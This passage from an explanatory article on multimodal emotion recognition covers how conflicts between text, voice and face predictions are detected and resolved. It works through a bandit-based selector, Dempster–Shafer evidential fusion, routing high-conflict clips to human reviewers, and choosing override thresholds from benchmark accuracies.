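One path is meant to improve fusion when conflicts are mild. Voice-only and face-only networks first learn to recognise emotions. A text network then learns to match their predictions, with more weight on the moments that best support the correct label. This may help the text network pick up emotional meaning that the words only hint at, but it may also make its predictions less independent of the voice and face, and so less useful for detecting a conflict.

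The other path is a selector that chooses among the fused prediction and the predictions from text, voice and face. Yu and colleagues treat this as a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which a program makes one choice per case and receives a reward for that choice alone. The reward is the probability that the chosen prediction gave to its own answer, counted as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong.

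Suppose a clip is negative, and the voice prediction is 80% negative, the fused prediction is 60% positive and the text prediction is 90% positive. The selector receives a reward of 0.8 for choosing the voice prediction, −0.6 for the fused prediction and −0.9 for the text prediction. Over many clips, it learns to favour predictions that are confident and right in similar circumstances.

DCR's accuracy on CH-SIMS fell from 72.4% on mild conflicts to 50.3% on severe ones. The best scores among three earlier models were 61.8% and 44.1%. The two groups make up the whole test set of 457 clips, so the "mild" group also includes clips whose modalities agree. A conflict counts as severe if any modality contradicts the overall label, so the words still match that label in some severe cases.

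The two scores also imply an overall accuracy of 65%, but Yu and colleagues report 81% for DCR on the same test set with two possible answers. The scores for the two groups must therefore come from a different measure or setup, so 50.3% does not mean that DCR did no better than chance.

The selector chose fusion less often when the conflict was severe, in 49% of severe cases compared with 62% of mild ones. In severe cases, it chose the text 25% of the time and the voice 20%. On the *Friends* dataset MELD, ordinary fusion had an F1 of 67.3, which rose to 68.1 with the improved fusion alone, 68.3 with the selector alone and 68.8 with both. Yu and colleagues don't report these separate scores for severe conflicts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement there comes from dropping modalities.

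### Combining evidence with Dempster's rule

An ordinary classifier may give two labels 50% each because it has no evidence, or because it has strong evidence for both. Evidential fusion distinguishes these cases by allowing part of the belief from each modality to remain unassigned to any label. It draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a framework for combining evidence from different sources.

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, train a network for each modality to output an amount of evidence e_k for each of K labels. The shares of belief, called masses, are

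S = K + Σ e_k

mass for label k = e_k / S

undecided mass = K / S

Suppose there are two labels and the text network outputs 7 units of evidence for "positive" and 1 for "negative". Then S is 10, and the masses are 0.7 positive, 0.1 negative and 0.2 undecided. Suppose the masses from the voice are 0.1 positive, 0.6 negative and 0.3 undecided. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the text by each mass from the voice.

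| | Voice positive (0.1) | Voice negative (0.6) | Voice undecided (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text positive (0.7) | 0.07 positive | 0.42 conflict | 0.21 positive |
| Text negative (0.1) | 0.01 conflict | 0.06 negative | 0.03 negative |
| Text undecided (0.2) | 0.02 positive | 0.12 negative | 0.06 undecided |

The conflict is 0.42 + 0.01 = 0.43. The rule discards it and divides the other masses by the remaining 0.57, so the combined masses are about 0.53 positive, 0.37 negative and 0.11 undecided. Splitting the undecided part equally gives a 58% probability of "positive".

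The undecided mass is now lower than it was for either modality alone, although the two contradict each other. A developer who looked only at that number would think the evidence had become clearer, so the system has to report the conflict separately. Yager's rule instead adds the conflict to the undecided mass, which would give 0.30 positive, 0.21 negative and 0.49 undecided.

Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when conflict is almost total, a problem known as Zadeh's paradox. If the text gives 0.99 to joy and 0.01 to neutral, while the voice gives 0.99 to anger and 0.01 to neutral, the rule assigns a probability of 1 to neutral. Usama and Jung prevent this by capping the evidence, so that some mass always remains undecided. In this example, moving 0.01 from each modality's top emotion to undecided would split the result almost evenly between joy and anger.

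Usama and Jung's model sorted IEMOCAP clips into four emotions from voice and text with 84.3% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for the best earlier model. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.042, compared with 0.153 for a standard network that joined the features. When the researchers replaced Dempster's rule with Yager's only at prediction, accuracy fell to 82.1% and the gap rose to 0.072. This comparison gave Dempster's rule an advantage, because they had trained the networks to produce masses for it.

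The rule also assumes that the modalities are independent given the label. A voice recording contains the words, so a voice network may count some of the text's evidence again. If two modalities both gave 0.6 positive, 0.1 negative and 0.3 undecided, the combined positive mass would be 0.82, which is reasonable if the sources are independent but too high if they share the same evidence. Usama and Jung found that the calibration errors of voice and text were only weakly correlated on average (0.16), though the correlation was higher for anger (0.28).

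### Passing clips to a person

Usama and Jung use the conflict value to choose clips for human review. Reviewing the 20% of IEMOCAP clips with the highest conflict would catch 80.2% of the model's errors, compared with 58.3% for the same share of clips with the most evenly spread probabilities and about 20% for clips chosen at random.

Part of this success comes from a training term that penalises low conflict on clips the model gets wrong. Without it, conflict still caught 71.2% of errors, so disagreement is informative even without the term. Conflict values from the full model also correlated at 0.57 with human ratings of how far the voice and words clashed in 300 clips. But ambiguity raises the conflict value too. Two modalities that both give 0.4 positive, 0.4 negative and 0.2 undecided have a conflict of 0.32, even though their outputs are identical.

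If the model is right on 84.3% of 1,000 clips, it makes 157 errors. Reviewing 200 clips would catch about 126 of them and leave 31 among the other 800, an error rate of 3.9%. The reviewers would also spend time on 74 clips that the model had classified correctly.

This calculation assumes that reviewers always know the right answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites research on empathy detection in which single-modality and fused models disagreed on the same examples that annotators were uncertain about. On such examples, a single reviewer's answer may be no more reliable than the model's, so some clips need several reviewers or a label that records the uncertainty. The paper also notes that people seem to treat a displayed disagreement as a general cue about whether to trust a system, not as evidence about the particular case. It may therefore be better for reviewers to judge each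 clip before seeing the model's predictions.

The system could also gather more evidence before it asks a person. *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts* (2026) studies a system that has scores from two sources and can pay for a score from a third or decline to answer. A voice assistant might gather the extra evidence by asking a follow-up question.

Al Nazi and colleagues cite findings that multimodal large language models tend to answer instead of abstaining and are severely overconfident when inputs conflict. Their benchmark includes an option to abstain, and human annotators decide when the evidence is too weak or contradictory for an answer. Developers using such a model would probably need to compare its answers from separate modalities instead of relying on its stated confidence.

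Usama and Jung describe three IEMOCAP clips that show what a conflict signal can and can't detect. In a sarcastic clip with happy words and an angry voice, conflict was 0.62 and the model correctly predicted "angry". In another, loud background music led the model to label a sad speaker neutral. Conflict was 0.58, so the clip would probably go to a reviewer, even though the cause was noise. In the last clip, a happy speaker's laughter resembled crying and the model predicted "sad". Both modalities were misleading in the same way, so conflict was only 0.12 and the error would probably go unnoticed.

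No method based on disagreement can catch that kind of error. The override doesn't act when the modalities agree, and DCR's selector can't choose a right answer if all four predictions are wrong. Shortcuts can create the same problem. If a classifier detects sarcasm from laughter in the soundtrack and from the set in the video, its voice and face predictions may agree only because both rely on shortcuts. Developers should therefore also review a random sample of low-conflict clips. In the example above, a random sample of 100 of the 800 unreviewed clips would contain about four errors.

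### Choosing an operating point

How readily a system should act on disagreement depends on how often real conflicts occur where people will use it. The next table shows this for the untrained override on CMU-MOSI. The override acts more often when the margin is smaller. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy on agreeing and conflict cases, and the last three columns combine these accuracies for different shares of conflict cases.

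| Margin τ | Agreeing cases | Conflict cases | Overall, 5% conflict | Overall, 15% conflict | Overall, 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 94.1% | 21.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 | 93.8% | 23.3% | 90.3% | 83.2% | 72.7% |
| 0.4 | 93.5% | 26.7% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| 0.3 | 92.5% | 33.9% | 89.6% | 83.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.2 | 86.4% | 48.9% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 75.2% |
| 0.1 | 72.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 70.6% |

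With 5% conflict, no override works best. With 15%, a margin of 0.3 is slightly better than no override, and with 30%, the best margin is 0.2. These values don't carry over to other models or datasets. On CH-SIMS v2, the override lowers overall accuracy at every margin even with 15% conflict.

A developer can compare two settings by calculating the share of conflict cases at which they perform equally well. If the override gains G points on conflict cases and loses L points on agreeing ones, it improves overall performance when the share of conflict cases is greater than L / (L + G). For a margin of 0.3 on CMU-MOSI, this threshold is 1.6 / (1.6 + 12.2), or about 12%.

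The developer can also weight errors by how serious they are. If errors on conflict cases mean missing distress behind cheerful words, errors on agreeing cases are false alarms, and missing distress is five times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can multiply G by five. This lowers the break-even share to about 3%.

The developer also has to count clips with correct words and a misleading voice or face. On MR-Bench-H, CoVeR with the override gains 1.3 points when the words mislead and loses 8.8 when the face does. Among clips of these two kinds, the override would help only if the words were the misleading part at least 87% of the time.

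Benchmarks are a poor guide to these shares. Conflict cases make up 16% of agreeing and conflict cases combined in the CMU-MOSI test set but only 1.2% in CMU-MOSEI, although the two collections contain similar videos. A safer approach is to draw a random sample from the intended setting and have people label each modality separately. If 10 of 200 clips were conflict cases, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%. Based on the CMU-MOSI figures, leaving the override off would be better anywhere in that range if all errors count equally.

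Developers can send human reviewers either a fixed number of clips or every clip whose conflict value exceeds a fixed threshold. If conflicts become more common, a fixed number keeps the workload stable but lets more errors through, while a fixed threshold can overwhelm the reviewers. When Usama and Jung applied their IEMOCAP model to Korean conversations without retraining, average conflict rose from 0.126 to 0.342, so a threshold chosen on IEMOCAP would probably have sent far more clips for review.
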